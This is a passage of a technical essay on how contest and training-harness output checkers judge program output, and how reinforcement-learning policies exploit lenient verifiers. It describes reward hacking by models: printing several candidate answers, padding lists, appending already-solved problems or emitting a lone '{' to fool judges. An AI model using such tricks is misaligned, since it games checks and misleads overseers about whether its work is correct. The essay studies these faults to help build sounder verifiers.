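In an interactive problem, the contestant's program exchanges messages with an interactor instead of reading a fixed input. A tutorial by PrinceOfPersia gives the example of guessing a secret number between 1 and 10⁹. The program prints a guess, and the interactor replies with 0 if the guess is too small, 2 if it is too large and 1 if it is right. The program has 50 guesses and must stop once it guesses the number.

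In testlib, `quit` skips the end-of-file test for interactors. Suppose the secret number is 7, and a program guesses it and then prints "done". If the interactor calls `quitf(_ok)` after the right guess, the program passes and nothing reads the "done".

The source gives no reason for this exemption, but the likely reason is that a checker reads a finished file, while an interactor reads from a program that may still be running. To find out whether more text is coming, `seekEof` has to wait until the program prints something or closes its output. If the program is waiting for another reply, neither side can continue, and the run lasts until the time limit.

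An author who wants to forbid text after the final answer has to add the test:

```cpp
if (!ouf.seekEof())
    quitf(_wa, "output after the final answer");
quitf(_ok, "guessed the number");
```

The problem statement should then tell contestants to end their program after the last answer, because a program that keeps running will time out.

PrinceOfPersia's sample interactor checks for the end of the output with `ouf.readEof()`, which fails on the newline after the last guess. One reader got the message "Expected EOF" and fixed it by switching to `seekEof`. Another suggested reading the end of the line first, which also works if the program prints exactly one newline and no spaces after the last guess.

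A separate checker doesn't by itself catch output that the interactor leaves unread. The interactor can write a log through a stream called `tout`, and if the interactor accepts, the checker reads this log as its `ouf`. The checker's automatic test therefore applies to the log, which contains the word "done" only if the interactor reads that word from the program and copies it.

The same reader also ran into this when a checker that left the log unread rejected it for extra information. The reader then wrote a checker that reads every token and accepts. This checker is harmless when the interactor has already judged the program, but in an ordinary problem it would accept any output.

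The guard has no rule for interactors either. If the author forgets to reject a program after 50 wrong guesses and returns from `main`, the interactor exits with code 0, which means acceptance.

### Older versions and ports

Authors keep testlib.h in the same directory as the program they are writing, so an old problem package may contain an old copy. In version 0.8.5, from 2013, `quit` tested for leftover output only when the verdict was `_ok`. A checker that awarded points or partial credit was therefore prefix-only unless its author added a test. Without one, a checker that gave full points for reading a 7 would also have given full points to the output "7 13". Interactors were already exempt, and the guard had the same rules for checkers and validators as it has now.

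The 2013 code can also treat a byte with the value 255 as the end of a file. It uses −1 as the end marker, and on ordinary PCs, where C++ treats the `char` type as signed, that byte also reads as −1. If a program prints 7, then this byte, then 13, the checker reads only the 7. Version 0.9.40 fixes this on PCs by using 255 as the marker. But Linux compilers for ARM processors normally treat `char` as unsigned, so there the byte still looks like the end of the file unless the checker is compiled with GCC's `-fsigned-char` option. A program is unlikely to print this byte by accident, because valid UTF-8 text never contains it.

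*Testlib (C++ and Python versions)* includes a Python port that some competitions on Yandex.Contest use, and testlib4j is a Java port. A port can copy testlib's functions but omit its end-of-file test. In testlib4j, for example, a checker is a method that returns its verdict to a framework. A simple one reads an integer from each file and returns OK if they are equal. That method does not check for leftover output, so it is sound only if the framework does so after the method returns. Running such a checker on the output "7 13" when the expected answer is 7 shows whether a port rejects the extra output.

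## Which differences in spacing, letter case and number format can be ignored

Testlib skips whitespace when it checks for leftover output, so it treats outputs that differ only in trailing whitespace as the same. Some checkers also ignore letter case, accept 0.50 for 0.5, or ignore the order of a list. Each of these allowances is harmless on some problems but lets wrong programs pass on others.

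### When normalization is safe

Let N be a function that takes a text and returns a simplified version of it. If o is the output and a is the reference answer, a checker that normalizes with N accepts when

$$N(o) = N(a)$$

N is safe for a problem if, on every possible test, only right outputs satisfy this equation.

If the normalization N changes nothing, the checker accepts no wrong outputs as long as the reference answer is right, but it rejects a correct 7 followed by an unexpected blank line. If N deletes everything, the checker accepts every output, right or wrong. Real checkers fall between these extremes. Adding another step M can make the checker accept more outputs but never fewer, because N(o) = N(a) implies M(N(o)) = M(N(a)). A step added to fix false rejects therefore always carries some risk of false accepts.

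Whether the risk is real depends on the problem. A wrong program usually prints something that would be right for a slightly different question, so N has to keep the possible answers to a problem distinct.

| Step | Harmless if the answer is | False accept if the task is |
|---|---|---|
| Trim both ends of each line | a single number | to draw a triangle of asterisks, centred with leading spaces |
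| Collapse each run of spaces to one | a list of numbers | to pad the words of a paragraph to a fixed line width |
| Treat line breaks as spaces | a sequence of n numbers | to divide people into teams, one team per line |
| Ignore letter case | "yes" or "no" | to swap upper and lower case in a string |
| Allow a numerical error | a distance | to count something exactly |
| Sort the tokens | a set of positions in any order | to sort a list |
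| Remove duplicates | a list in which the statement allows repeats | to print prime factors with repeats |

A checker that ignores case is useless for a case-swapping problem, because a program that prints its input unchanged differs from the right answer only in case and so passes every test. A checker that sorts the tokens before comparing them has the same flaw on a sorting problem, since the input list and the sorted list contain the same tokens.

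Removing duplicates is hard to justify for almost any problem. If the correct list has repeats, they are part of the answer, and if it has none, an output with repeats is normally wrong. A checker that compares lists as sets removes duplicates, perhaps without its author intending it.

Whether line breaks can be ignored depends on the task. Suppose a program must divide four people into teams and print one team per line. One program prints "1 2" and then "3 4", while another prints "1" and then "2 3 4". Both outputs contain the same tokens in the same order, so a checker that treats line breaks as spaces can't distinguish them. The same problem occurs with a grid whose shape is part of the answer, because two rows of three numbers and three rows of two can give the same six tokens. But if the input fixes the shape, the line breaks carry no information. A problem author can also make them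 redundant by asking for the size of each team before its members.

Collapsing whitespace is much safer than deleting it. A checker that deletes all whitespace turns "2 3" into "23", so it would accept "2 3" as the smallest prime factor of 529, which is 23.

### Tolerances for real numbers

A tolerance doesn't fit the definition of N. If a checker allows an error of 0.01, then 0 matches 0.008 and 0.008 matches 0.016, but 0 doesn't match 0.016. No function N can produce this result, because if N is equal within each of the first two pairs, it is also equal for the third. Rounding fits the definition but can separate close values. To two decimals, 0.1249 rounds to 0.12 and 0.1251 rounds to 0.13. Checkers therefore usually measure the difference between the two numbers. The safety condition is still that the rule should accept only the values that the problem allows.

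The default output validator in the Kattis format has an absolute and a relative tolerance. If an author sets both, an output x matches a reference value y when

$$|x - y| \le \varepsilon_{\text{abs}} \quad \text{or} \quad |x - y| \le \varepsilon_{\text{rel}}\,|y|$$

The absolute tolerance helps when the answer y is close to zero, and the relative tolerance helps when y is large. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and an answer of 10⁹, the permitted error is 1,000. That may be acceptable for a distance, but a count that is off by 1,000 is wrong.

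If an author sets a tolerance, Kattis accepts numbers in any valid notation, so 3.14000000e-2 matches 0.0314. Without a tolerance, the tokens have to match exactly, so 2.50 doesn't match 2.5.

Comparing tokens as numbers can make a checker accept wrong output, because some strings of digits aren't numbers. If the task is to print a five-digit binary code and the correct output is "00101", then "101" is wrong, but a checker that converts both to integers accepts it.

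### What contest tools ignore by default

ICPC's notes for its World Finals allow leading and trailing whitespace and treat any run of whitespace as equivalent to any other, so a line break can replace a space. Misspellings, wrong letter case and debugging prints all make an output wrong. A problem can override these rules only if its statement says so explicitly. Under these rules, a program may print its numbers on separate lines, and a checker that ignores the line breaks isn't making a false accept. The team problem would need an explicit exception and a comparison that enforces it.

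Verhoeff and colleagues say the standard ICPC tool for checking output compares tokens and lets problem authors set how it treats numerical error and whether case and spacing matter. They also tell authors to specify the output as far as necessary, and list trailing blanks, leading zeroes and empty lines as oddities to consider. Their sample problem asks for either the word "impossible" or two integers. No two possible answers differ only in case or in the amount of spacing, so any setting for case and spacing would be safe.

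The tools differ in what they ignore by default. The Kattis validator ignores case unless the `case_sensitive` option is set, so an organiser who wants the World Finals rule on case has to switch it on. A second option, `space_change_sensitive`, makes the amount of whitespace matter.

The tokens checker in Pisek has nearly the opposite defaults. According to Piskoviste, it ignores spaces but ignores newlines only at the end of the file, and authors can relax it with `tokens_ignore_newlines` and `tokens_ignore_case`. *Checkers*, a help page for the programming problem site Eolymp, describes two built-in checkers for printed text, one that compares line by line and one that compares token by token.

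| Difference from the reference answer | Kattis default | Pisek tokens | Eolymp lines | Eolymp tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces between tokens | ignored | ignored | rejected | ignored |
| Line break instead of a space | ignored | rejected | rejected | ignored |
| Blank lines at the end | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Different letter case | ignored | rejected | rejected | author chooses |
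| 0.50 instead of 0.5 | rejected | rejected | rejected | ignored |

The same submission can pass on one system and fail on another even though both "compare tokens". Anyone who moves problems between systems, as builders of training sets often do, needs to copy the checker's options as well as the tests.

### Comparison code in benchmarks and training systems

APPS, a collection of programming problems from 2021, came with a checker that later projects copied and edited. LiveCodeBench (2024), a benchmark that keeps adding new contest problems, uses a version in which its developers fixed some unhandled edge cases and simplified the code to suit the problems they had collected. The AI developer inclusionAI then adapted LiveCodeBench's code for its reinforcement learning system, AReaL, in *Support functioncall for math and code verify*. By default, the AReaL version loads a file of APPS problems,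 so it checks them with code that was simplified for LiveCodeBench's problems.

For printed output, the inclusionAI code tries several comparisons and accepts if any of them succeeds:

1. It strips whitespace from both ends of the output and the reference answer, and compares the texts.
2. It strips every line of the output as well, and compares again.
3. It splits the reference answer into lines, strips them and drops the empty ones, and compares this list with the output's lines. It then drops the output's empty lines too and tries once more.
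4. If any line it looks at isn't made up purely of digits, it converts each line to a floating-point number. It accepts if the two lists have the same length and NumPy's `allclose` function finds the numbers close enough.

Every step compares whole texts or lists of equal length, so when the answer is 7, the code rejects both "7 13" and a 7 with a 13 on the next line. The problem is in step 4. A chain like this accepts an output if any of its comparisons does, so one unsafe comparison anywhere in it makes the whole chain unsafe.

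By default, `allclose` permits an error of 10⁻⁵ times the expected value, plus 10⁻⁸. The test for digits is meant to exempt whole numbers from this tolerance, but it misses negative ones because a minus sign isn't a digit. If the answer is −1000000, the code accepts −1000003. A decimal point isn't a digit either, so for the answer 1000000 the code rejects "1000003" but accepts "1000003.0". Python programs print whole-number results with this ".0" when they divide with `/` instead of `//`.

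The same code is also stricter than a contest judge in places. It never collapses spaces inside a line, so it rejects "7  13", with two spaces, when the expected output is "7 13". Because it converts whole lines to numbers, it can't apply a numeric tolerance to a line with two real numbers.

Two more fallbacks, probably left over from an earlier version of the checker, are commented out. One turns each line into a set of tokens and then compares the sets of lines, ignoring order and repeats at both levels. It would accept "3 2" when the expected output is "2 2 3". The other does the same after rounding each number to three decimals, so it would accept 0 when the expected output is 0.0004. Some active code still builds the sets, but nothing compares them. Because each project edits its own copy of the "APPS checker", users can tell which comparisons a particular harness runs only by reading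 its file.

The inclusionAI code has a separate branch for problems in which the model writes a function and the tests compare its return value. If the expected value is a list, this branch also accepts a value equal to the list's first item. This makes sense for datasets that wrap each expected value in a one-item list. But if the expected value is itself the list [2, 3, 5], a function passes when it returns only 2, which is the prefix-only fault applied to return values instead of printed text.

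CCFlows, whose harness builds on Hugging Face's version of the APPS code, normalizes more and has fewer fallbacks. It converts both texts to lower case and replaces every run of whitespace, including line breaks, with one space. After its length check on complete tests, two tokens match if they are identical, equal as integers, or less than 0.01 apart as floating-point numbers.

That last rule applies to integers too. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so near 10¹⁸ the representable values are 128 apart, and 10¹⁸ + 1 becomes 10¹⁸. The code first finds that the two integers differ, then converts them to floating point, finds a difference of zero and accepts. A program that loses precision by doing integer arithmetic in floating point makes the same error, and test sets often include large answers to expose it.

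A fixed tolerance of 0.01 is also too loose for small answers and too tight for large ones. If a problem asks for a probability to six decimals and the answer is 0.003, the code accepts 0. If the answer is around 10⁹ and the problem allows a relative error of 10⁻⁶, the code rejects an output off by 0.02.

The table shows how both programs handle these cases, with wrong verdicts in bold. It assumes the usual contest rule on whitespace and a maximum allowed error of 10⁻⁶ for real-number answers.

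| Reference answer | Output | Right? | CCFlows | inclusionAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 13 | No | reject | reject |
| 7 13 | 7 and 13 on separate lines | Yes | accept | **reject** |
| aBc | abc | No | **accept** | reject |
| 00101 (a code) | 101 | No | **accept** | reject |
| 1000000 | 1000003.0 | No | reject | **accept** |
| −1000000 | −1000003 | No | reject | **accept** |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ + 1, written out in digits | No | **accept** | reject |
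| 0.003 | 0 | No | **accept** | reject |
| 0.5 0.25 | 0.50 0.25 | Yes | accept | **reject** |

Neither program accepts trailing output here, but they otherwise have little in common. Their underlying weakness is that each applies one rule to every problem, even though the differences that are safe to ignore vary by problem.

CodeContests+, the extended version of the CodeContests dataset, instead uses a comparison chosen for each problem. Wang and colleagues had a language-model agent read the problem statement and decide whether several answers could be valid, often from a phrase such as "output any one of them". If not, the agent picked a ready-made checker to suit the output format. The comparison can therefore ignore case for "yes" and "no" but respect it when the task is to swap upper and lower case. The agent can still choose the wrong checker, particularly because a line of letters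 looks much the same in both kinds of problem.

*ScaleBox* (2026), a system for verifying model-written code, chains its comparisons in a safer way. To save time, it first checks whether the output exactly matches the reference answer, and runs the problem's custom checker only if it doesn't. If the reference answer is right, an identical output is also right, so the first stage adds no false accepts. A more lenient first stage would send fewer outputs to the slow custom checker, but any output accepted by the lenient match would skip that checker entirely.

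### How lenient a checker needs to be

Under strict comparison, a program with the right algorithm can fail every test because it prints two spaces where the reference answer has one. In training, it then receives the same reward as a program that doesn't work. Eolymp recommends its tokens checker to authors who don't want to fail a correct solution over a stray space.

Letter case is more a matter of taste. The World Finals rule is defensible because contestants can copy the required word from the statement or sample output. A developer who mainly wants to train a model to find algorithms may prefer to accept "Yes" for "YES". Ignoring case does no harm if no two distinct answers to the problem differ only in case.

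Partial credit of the kind Fireworks AI describes is a poor substitute for choosing the right comparison, because it reduces the penalty for a wrong answer as well as for a stray space.

None of these arguments justifies ignoring additional tokens. PEGWiki's *Judge:Help/check.cpp*, a short C++ judge, tolerates extra spaces and blank lines but still checks for extra output. It compares the tokens in the two files one non-blank line at a time, and rejects if the tokens differ or if only one file has a line left. If the expected answer is 7, it accepts a 7 surrounded by any number of spaces and blank lines, and rejects "7 13", "7 done" and an empty output. It also keeps the breaks between non-blank lines, so it would judge the team problem correctly but reject some layouts that the World Finals rule allows.

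Removing whitespace differences leaves the program's whole answer intact, but a checker that discards tokens does part of the task the problem set for the program. To accept "7 13", for example, the checker has to pick one of the two numbers. One could argue for more leniency with "The answer is 7", since it contains only one number and the program has found the factor.

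## What a trained model can gain from each kind of checker

Training uses only the rewards that a model's programs receive, and the model has no access to the checker's code. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states formally that when the reward is 0 or 1, training maximizes the probability of acceptance, averaged over problems and sampled responses. Correctness affects the reward only as far as the checker detects it. Training would therefore favor a wrong way of printing output if it passed more often than a single honest answer.

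### Several candidate answers in one output

Suppose a program can't compute the answer to a test but can narrow it down to a few candidates. Exactly one answer is right, and the candidates are right with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …. Under a sound checker the program should print the likeliest candidate, which passes with probability p₁. Under an any-match checker it can print k candidates and pass with probability

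$$P_{\text{any}}(k) = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k$$

Extra candidates don't help against a prefix-only checker that reads one answer, because the program still passes with probability at most p₁.

With the usual binary reward, a program has to pass all T tests. If the tests are independent, its chance is the single-test chance raised to the power T. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 and ten tests, an any-match checker gives

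$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001, \qquad 0.8^{10} \approx 0.107, \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$$

for one, two and three candidates. Printing all three makes full reward about 600 times as likely. If the reward were the share of tests passed, the same trick would raise its expected value only from 0.5 to 0.95.

The table gives the chance of passing all ten tests under several reading rules, counting a checker crash as a rejection.

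| Reading rule | Likeliest candidate alone | Three candidates, likeliest first | Likeliest candidate, then "done" | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal token lists (sound) | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First token | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Pairs from `zip` | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Last token | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any token | 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.001 | 0 |

The `zip` row is a warning against calling all prefix-only checkers harmless, since that rule rewards an empty output.

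Adding tests makes a program that guesses less likely to pass. With 100 tests, the three candidates pass an any-match checker only about 0.6% of the time, because each test has a 5% chance that the right answer is missing from the list. But more tests don't help if the list always contains the answer. In a yes-or-no problem, a program that prints both words passes every test without reading the input. For the smallest prime factor of a number n up to 10⁹, a program could print every integer from 2 to 31,622 and then n itself. The smallest prime factor is either at most √n or equal to n, so it's always in the list, and the output takes less than 200 kilobytes.

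Contest files often put many cases in one test, which makes it harder to pass by printing every possible answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, and a checker that searches for the complete reference answer as one string won't find it in "YES NO". A checker that only tests whether each expected token occurs somewhere in the output will still accept those two words.

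Excessive normalization pays in a related way, with a single answer on the page. If a checker compares N(o) with N(a), an output o passes with the total probability of all the answers that N makes equal to it:

$$P_N(o) = \sum_{a:\,N(a)=N(o)} p(a)$$

In most problems only one possible answer passes, so the program gains nothing. When the problem is to swap upper and lower case, all 1,024 ways to capitalize a ten-letter word pass.

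### Programs that run several algorithms

Treating tests as independent is reasonable for a program that guesses separately on each input. But a language model is more often unsure which algorithm works or what an ambiguous sentence in the problem statement means. A correct algorithm gives the right answer on every test, so this uncertainty doesn't compound across tests.

Suppose the model can write three algorithms, at most one of which is correct, and their probabilities of being correct are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. A program that runs only the first passes all the tests with probability 0.5, ignoring lucky passes. A program that runs all three and prints every result passes an any-match checker with probability at least 0.95. The gain is a factor of 1.9 instead of 600, but adding tests doesn't reduce it.

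The true chance may be higher, because one algorithm can succeed on inputs where another fails. If a greedy method solves the small inputs and a slower search solves the awkward ones, the program passes even though neither algorithm solves every input.

Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. Under an any-match checker, a single program that runs several algorithms and prints each result can score something like the pass@k of those algorithms. However, the algorithms share one time limit, and a crash in any of them can fail the run. Under a prefix-only checker, only the first algorithm's result counts, so running the others wastes time.

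### What prefix-only reading leaves unpunished

If the first value is right, a prefix-only checker gives a program the same reward whether it stops there or goes on to print debugging messages, an explanation or random characters. Training therefore doesn't discourage the extra output. The extra output earns the model no more reward, but printing it may become a habit that makes the model's programs fail under stricter rules, such as ICPC's.

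A worse problem arises when a second program reads the same output differently. Suppose the training checker reads the first token and an evaluation harness reads the last. If the correct answer is 7, a program that prints "7 13" is rewarded in training but fails the evaluation. If the second program is instead a script that uses the answer, it uses 13 even though the log records the result as verified.

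If a judging system combines the two rules and accepts when either the first-token or the last-token comparison succeeds, a program can print its best candidate first and its second best last, and pass with probability p₁ + p₂. In the running example, that is 0.8 per test, compared with at most 0.5 under either rule alone.

### Partial credit for extra candidates

Some reward functions score the overlap between the output and the reference instead of accepting or rejecting. Recall is the share of the right items that the output contains, and precision is the share of the output's items that are right. F1 is their harmonic mean, and F2 is a version that gives recall more weight. If there is one right item and the output lists k candidates that include it, recall is 1, precision is 1/k, F1 is 2/(k + 1) and F2 is 5/(k + 4). With the same three probabilities, the expected rewards on one test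 are:

| Reward | One candidate | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-match, or recall | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| F2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.679 |
| F1 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.475 |

F1 is often used to discourage padded answers, and it keeps long lists from raising the expected score. But adding a second candidate still raises it whenever p₂ is more than half of p₁, as it is here.

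### Advantages in a group of eight

GRPO uses these rewards to update the policy. For example, a group of eight programs for one problem might contain two correct programs, three that print several candidate answers including the right one, and three that fail outright. If the checker accepts the multi-candidate programs, the rewards have mean 0.625 and standard deviation 0.484. If it rejects them, only the two correct programs score 1.

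| Programs | Advantage if the checker accepts several candidates | Advantage if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| 3 multi-candidate | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 3 other failures | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The faulty checker rewards wrong programs and also reduces the advantage of correct ones. An accepted program's advantage is √((1 − q)/q), which falls as q, the share of the group that passes, rises. The two correct programs have a total advantage of 3.46 under the sound checker and 1.55 under the faulty one, which gives the multi-candidate programs a total of 2.32. If all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero, so a policy that has settled into printing several candidates gets no incentive to return to printing one.

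A multi-candidate program that earns the same advantage as a correct one may still not overtake it on a given problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, recall the known result that when training penalizes drift from the starting model, two responses with equal rewards keep their original relative odds at the optimum. Under plain gradient steps on one problem, the more common response gains probability faster. Correct programs should therefore keep their lead on problems the model already mostly solves, and multi-candidate programs have their best chance of overtaking them on problems it can seldom solve.

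### Whether the policy finds the fault

A fault earns nothing until the policy happens to trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how far this explains which faults a policy learns to exploit. Their verifiers were language models that judged mathematics answers and had known weaknesses, such as accepting a lone "{". For each such pattern they computed an exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses per training step:

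$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

N is the number of responses per step (256 in their runs), and the propensity is how often the starting policy produces the pattern.

The 36 main runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against seven judges. In 12 runs the model learned to exploit a pattern, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 of those runs was it also the pattern that the judge accepted most readily. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early responses. An accepted response therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems.

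However, Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on data that contained the patterns before they saw any exploitation. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model matched any of the 14 patterns, and three control runs without that data showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

The same arithmetic applies to an any-match checker. Suppose it accepts 60% of programs that print several candidate answers, and each training step includes 256 samples on problems that use it. If one program in 10,000 prints several candidates, the checker rewards one about every 65 steps. If one in 100 does, it rewards about 1.5 per step. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became established, but this threshold comes from one small model and a short training run. Human contest submissions rarely print several answers, so a model that learned from them probably starts closer to one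 in 10,000.

It also matters how many problems share the fault, because one set of parameters serves them all. Suppose the policy prints several candidates equally often on every problem, a fraction u of the checkers accept such output, and a share V of all programs passes. Before the division by the standard deviation, an accepted program has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one −V. The average over problems is

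$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

If a quarter of all programs pass, a model will learn to print extra output after its answer only when more than a quarter of the checkers accept it, because the sound checkers reject it.

Li, Pandey and Chen derived a more careful version of this condition and tested the idea on a tiny transformer that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong string, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong string. Before training, wrong strings made up about 0.128 of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. After training, the share was 0.025 when every problem had its own wrong string and 0.160 when all 64 had the same one. The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 was within the margin of error, but at the next higher learning rate it was 0.60. When they gave each problem separate parameters, sharing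 wrong strings made almost no difference.

One any-match checker among hundreds of sound ones is therefore unlikely to teach a model to print several answers on every problem. A model could still learn to do this on a type of problem it can recognise. Yes-or-no problems seem the most likely case, because if a dataset checks them all with the same any-match code, printing "YES NO" passes every one.

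### Cases in code tasks

There seems to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 of a model trained on contest problems learning to print several answers or extra text because a checker rewarded doing so. The gains given above for contest programs were calculated rather than observed.

*X-Coder* (2026), which trained models for competitive programming, comes closest to a direct search for programs that print multiple answers. It examined 700 programs by its reinforcement-learned model, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems, and found some form of cheating in 60. In 56 of these, the model had hard-coded sample inputs and outputs from memory, and in the other four it printed a constant or another degenerate guess. None was classified as giving multiple answers. Of the 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test. This is decent evidence that printing multiple answers doesn't appear spontaneously,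 but weak evidence about the effect of any-match checkers, because the model may never have trained against one.

There is a clear case of multi-candidate output in SQL, the language of database queries. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) used GRPO to train CodeGemma-7B to write queries, with a relaxed match that gave partial reward for partly correct results. One question asked for the city where an athlete had won the most medals. The right answer was Kuala Lumpur, but the model's query returned every city where the athlete had won a medal. The same query with a different name earned 101 points, so training kept reinforcing it. A second model in the study, SQLCoder, didn't develop this behavior.

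CodeGemma's trick has the two features identified in the calculations. The reward function searched for the right answer among others, and a single template worked across many questions.

*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) examines SQL rewards that run a query on one database and compare the result with the reference, which a wrong query can match by coincidence. Requiring a match on several databases cut the share of deliberate hacks that earned full reward from 54.1% to 1.9%, and the share of ordinary buggy queries that did so from 29.5% to 16.8%. But testing on more databases would not have stopped a query that returns all of an athlete's cities, because the result includes the right city on any database and a relaxed match would still reward it.

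A code-search experiment shows the effect of partial credit with less drama. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to list the files in a code repository that were relevant to an issue. On the benchmark SWE-bench Lite it scored as follows:

| Training | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| With F1 as the reward | 72.7 | 64.8 |
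| With F2 as the reward | 75.8 | 47.0 |

F2 gave the model no reason to shorten its lists, rather than teaching it to pad them. About half the files the model named were irrelevant both before and after training with F2. Training with F1 removed many of the irrelevant files, but recall was three points lower than with F2.

Models can learn to satisfy a reward that searches for a string, if the string is easy to produce. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) deliberately planted such a fault. The code reward accepted any program that passed the tests or contained the keyword `else`, and the model learned to add pointless `else` statements. In a mathematics version, the reward accepted any negative number, and the model learned to put a minus sign in front of its answer. Neither trick involves several candidates, and both are far easier to find by chance than a program that runs three algorithms.

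Code rewards with natural faults can also accept many wrong programs without the model learning to exploit those faults. Zhang trained models on the same 250 MBPP tasks with either the original tests or the larger suite. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points in the main model family, but the share of false accepts settled within the first steps and didn't grow over 400 steps. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. On held-out tasks, the version trained with the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher. The models were small, and the faults were weak tests rather than errors in parsing printed output, but the result fits the idea that a policy is mostly rewarded for wrong programs it was already producing.

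### Cases in mathematics tasks

In mathematics, the reward function has to extract a final answer from the model's written reasoning, often from a LaTeX `\boxed{}` expression. As with printed output, it matters which answer the function takes. *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, from NVIDIA's reinforcement learning library, includes a function that finds the last boxed expression. If the reward compares only that expression with the correct answer, a model gains nothing by boxing three candidates.

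A model can gain more reward from a checker that extracts answers loosely. In the mathematics part of Ray's experiments, a deliberately buggy verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses, many of them because the right number appeared somewhere before a wrong final answer. An existing open-source tool, math-verify, accepted all 10 responses that gave the right value only in running prose, without the marked final answer that Ray's stricter rule required.

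Ray then ran a simple search that kept and mutated the response templates that scored well. With the buggy verifier, the average reward reached 0.967, but a strict verifier accepted only 15.4% of the same responses. A separate random search found a rewarded wrong response within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all of them. Ray supplied the templates, including the exploits, so the experiment shows how quickly feedback finds a loophole that is already being sampled, but not how often a language model would sample it.

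*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 solutions per problem, and used another language model to judge each solution step by step. Without rules on format, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The judge evaluated the appended problem and gave a perfect score of 1.0, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

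Rahman and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward unless a solution had a single answer tag, a single boxed expression and nothing after the answer. The last condition is an end-of-file check, which a testlib user would recognize. Their case also shows that trailing output can gain a model a lot of reward when the judge reads past the first answer and later text determines what it judges. A prefix-only checker would not have had this weakness.

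A model-based judge can also reward output that contains no answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy trained with rewards from a trained verifier learned to output a lone "{" or long stretches of meaningless text. The researchers sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o's scores of the responses as a reference. After about 450 iterations, the trained verifier's rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's scores, and training eventually collapsed. Rewards from the other verifiers they tested stayed close to GPT-4o's scores.

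Lyu and colleagues studied the same weakness. Their code passes the judge the last non-empty boxed answer, or the last 1,000 characters of the response if there is no box, so a response of just "{" reaches the judge unchanged. Returning a reward of 0 for a missing box would have blocked every pattern in their study, but it would also have failed correct answers without a box.

### Longer answers in other tasks

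Question answering supplies more examples, perhaps because its graders are often lenient about wording. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which presents a method for teaching models to use search results, reports that an exact-match reward led to very long answers that were more likely to include the right one, so it used F1 instead. A strict comparison would have rejected those long answers, so the "exact match" reward presumably tested whether the right answer occurred in the response.

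With *MaskSearch* (2025), another search-training method, a recall reward made the model pad its answers with irrelevant information. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the model then listed several candidates in the remaining space. Using a language-model judge instead of a formula raised scores by 34.71 and 19.48 over the other two rewards.

In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names the emotions in a recording listed more and more emotion words, because the metric ignored synonyms and each new word could match. *AffectGPT-RL* tested three penalties, which multiply the reward by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.67 when the model lists eight words and the reference has four. The 0.5 penalty is the reference length divided by the output length. If there is one right answer, the expected reward for k candidates under this penalty is the average of their probabilities, which can't exceed p₁,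 the probability of the most likely candidate. Listing extra candidates therefore can't raise the expected reward above p₁, as it can under F1.

During training in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a dialogue model that was supposed to write one reply also wrote alternatives in parentheses, and a small Qwen judge rewarded it for doing so. This worked less well on a much stronger judge, which the researchers considered too expensive to use in training.

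Answers can also grow longer for reasons other than guessing. With one of the rewards in *SanSi* (2026), a question-answering model's average answer grew from 2.6 to 3.6 words, and the share that contained the right answer plus extra words rose from 2.0% to 17.5%. A typical example was "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates". The grader classed 95.6% of these longer answers as correct and only 1.2% as hedged. Normalization was part of the cause. The reward treated many answers with one added word as equal to the shorter form, so the model scored no higher for leaving the word out.

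## How reliable the checkers in training datasets are

A policy can exploit only the checkers it trains against, and for most contest problems these aren't the ones the contest used. Wang and colleagues note that contest sites publish their problem statements but not their test cases. The original checkers are usually missing too. Wang and colleagues compared CodeContests+ with seven earlier datasets and benchmarks, none of which has custom checkers.

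On more than 4,000 problems in the original CodeContests, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions that Wang and colleagues tried. They blame these rejections on invalid test inputs and the lack of custom checkers. A model can learn almost nothing from such a problem, because nearly every program fails.

### Leaving the problems out

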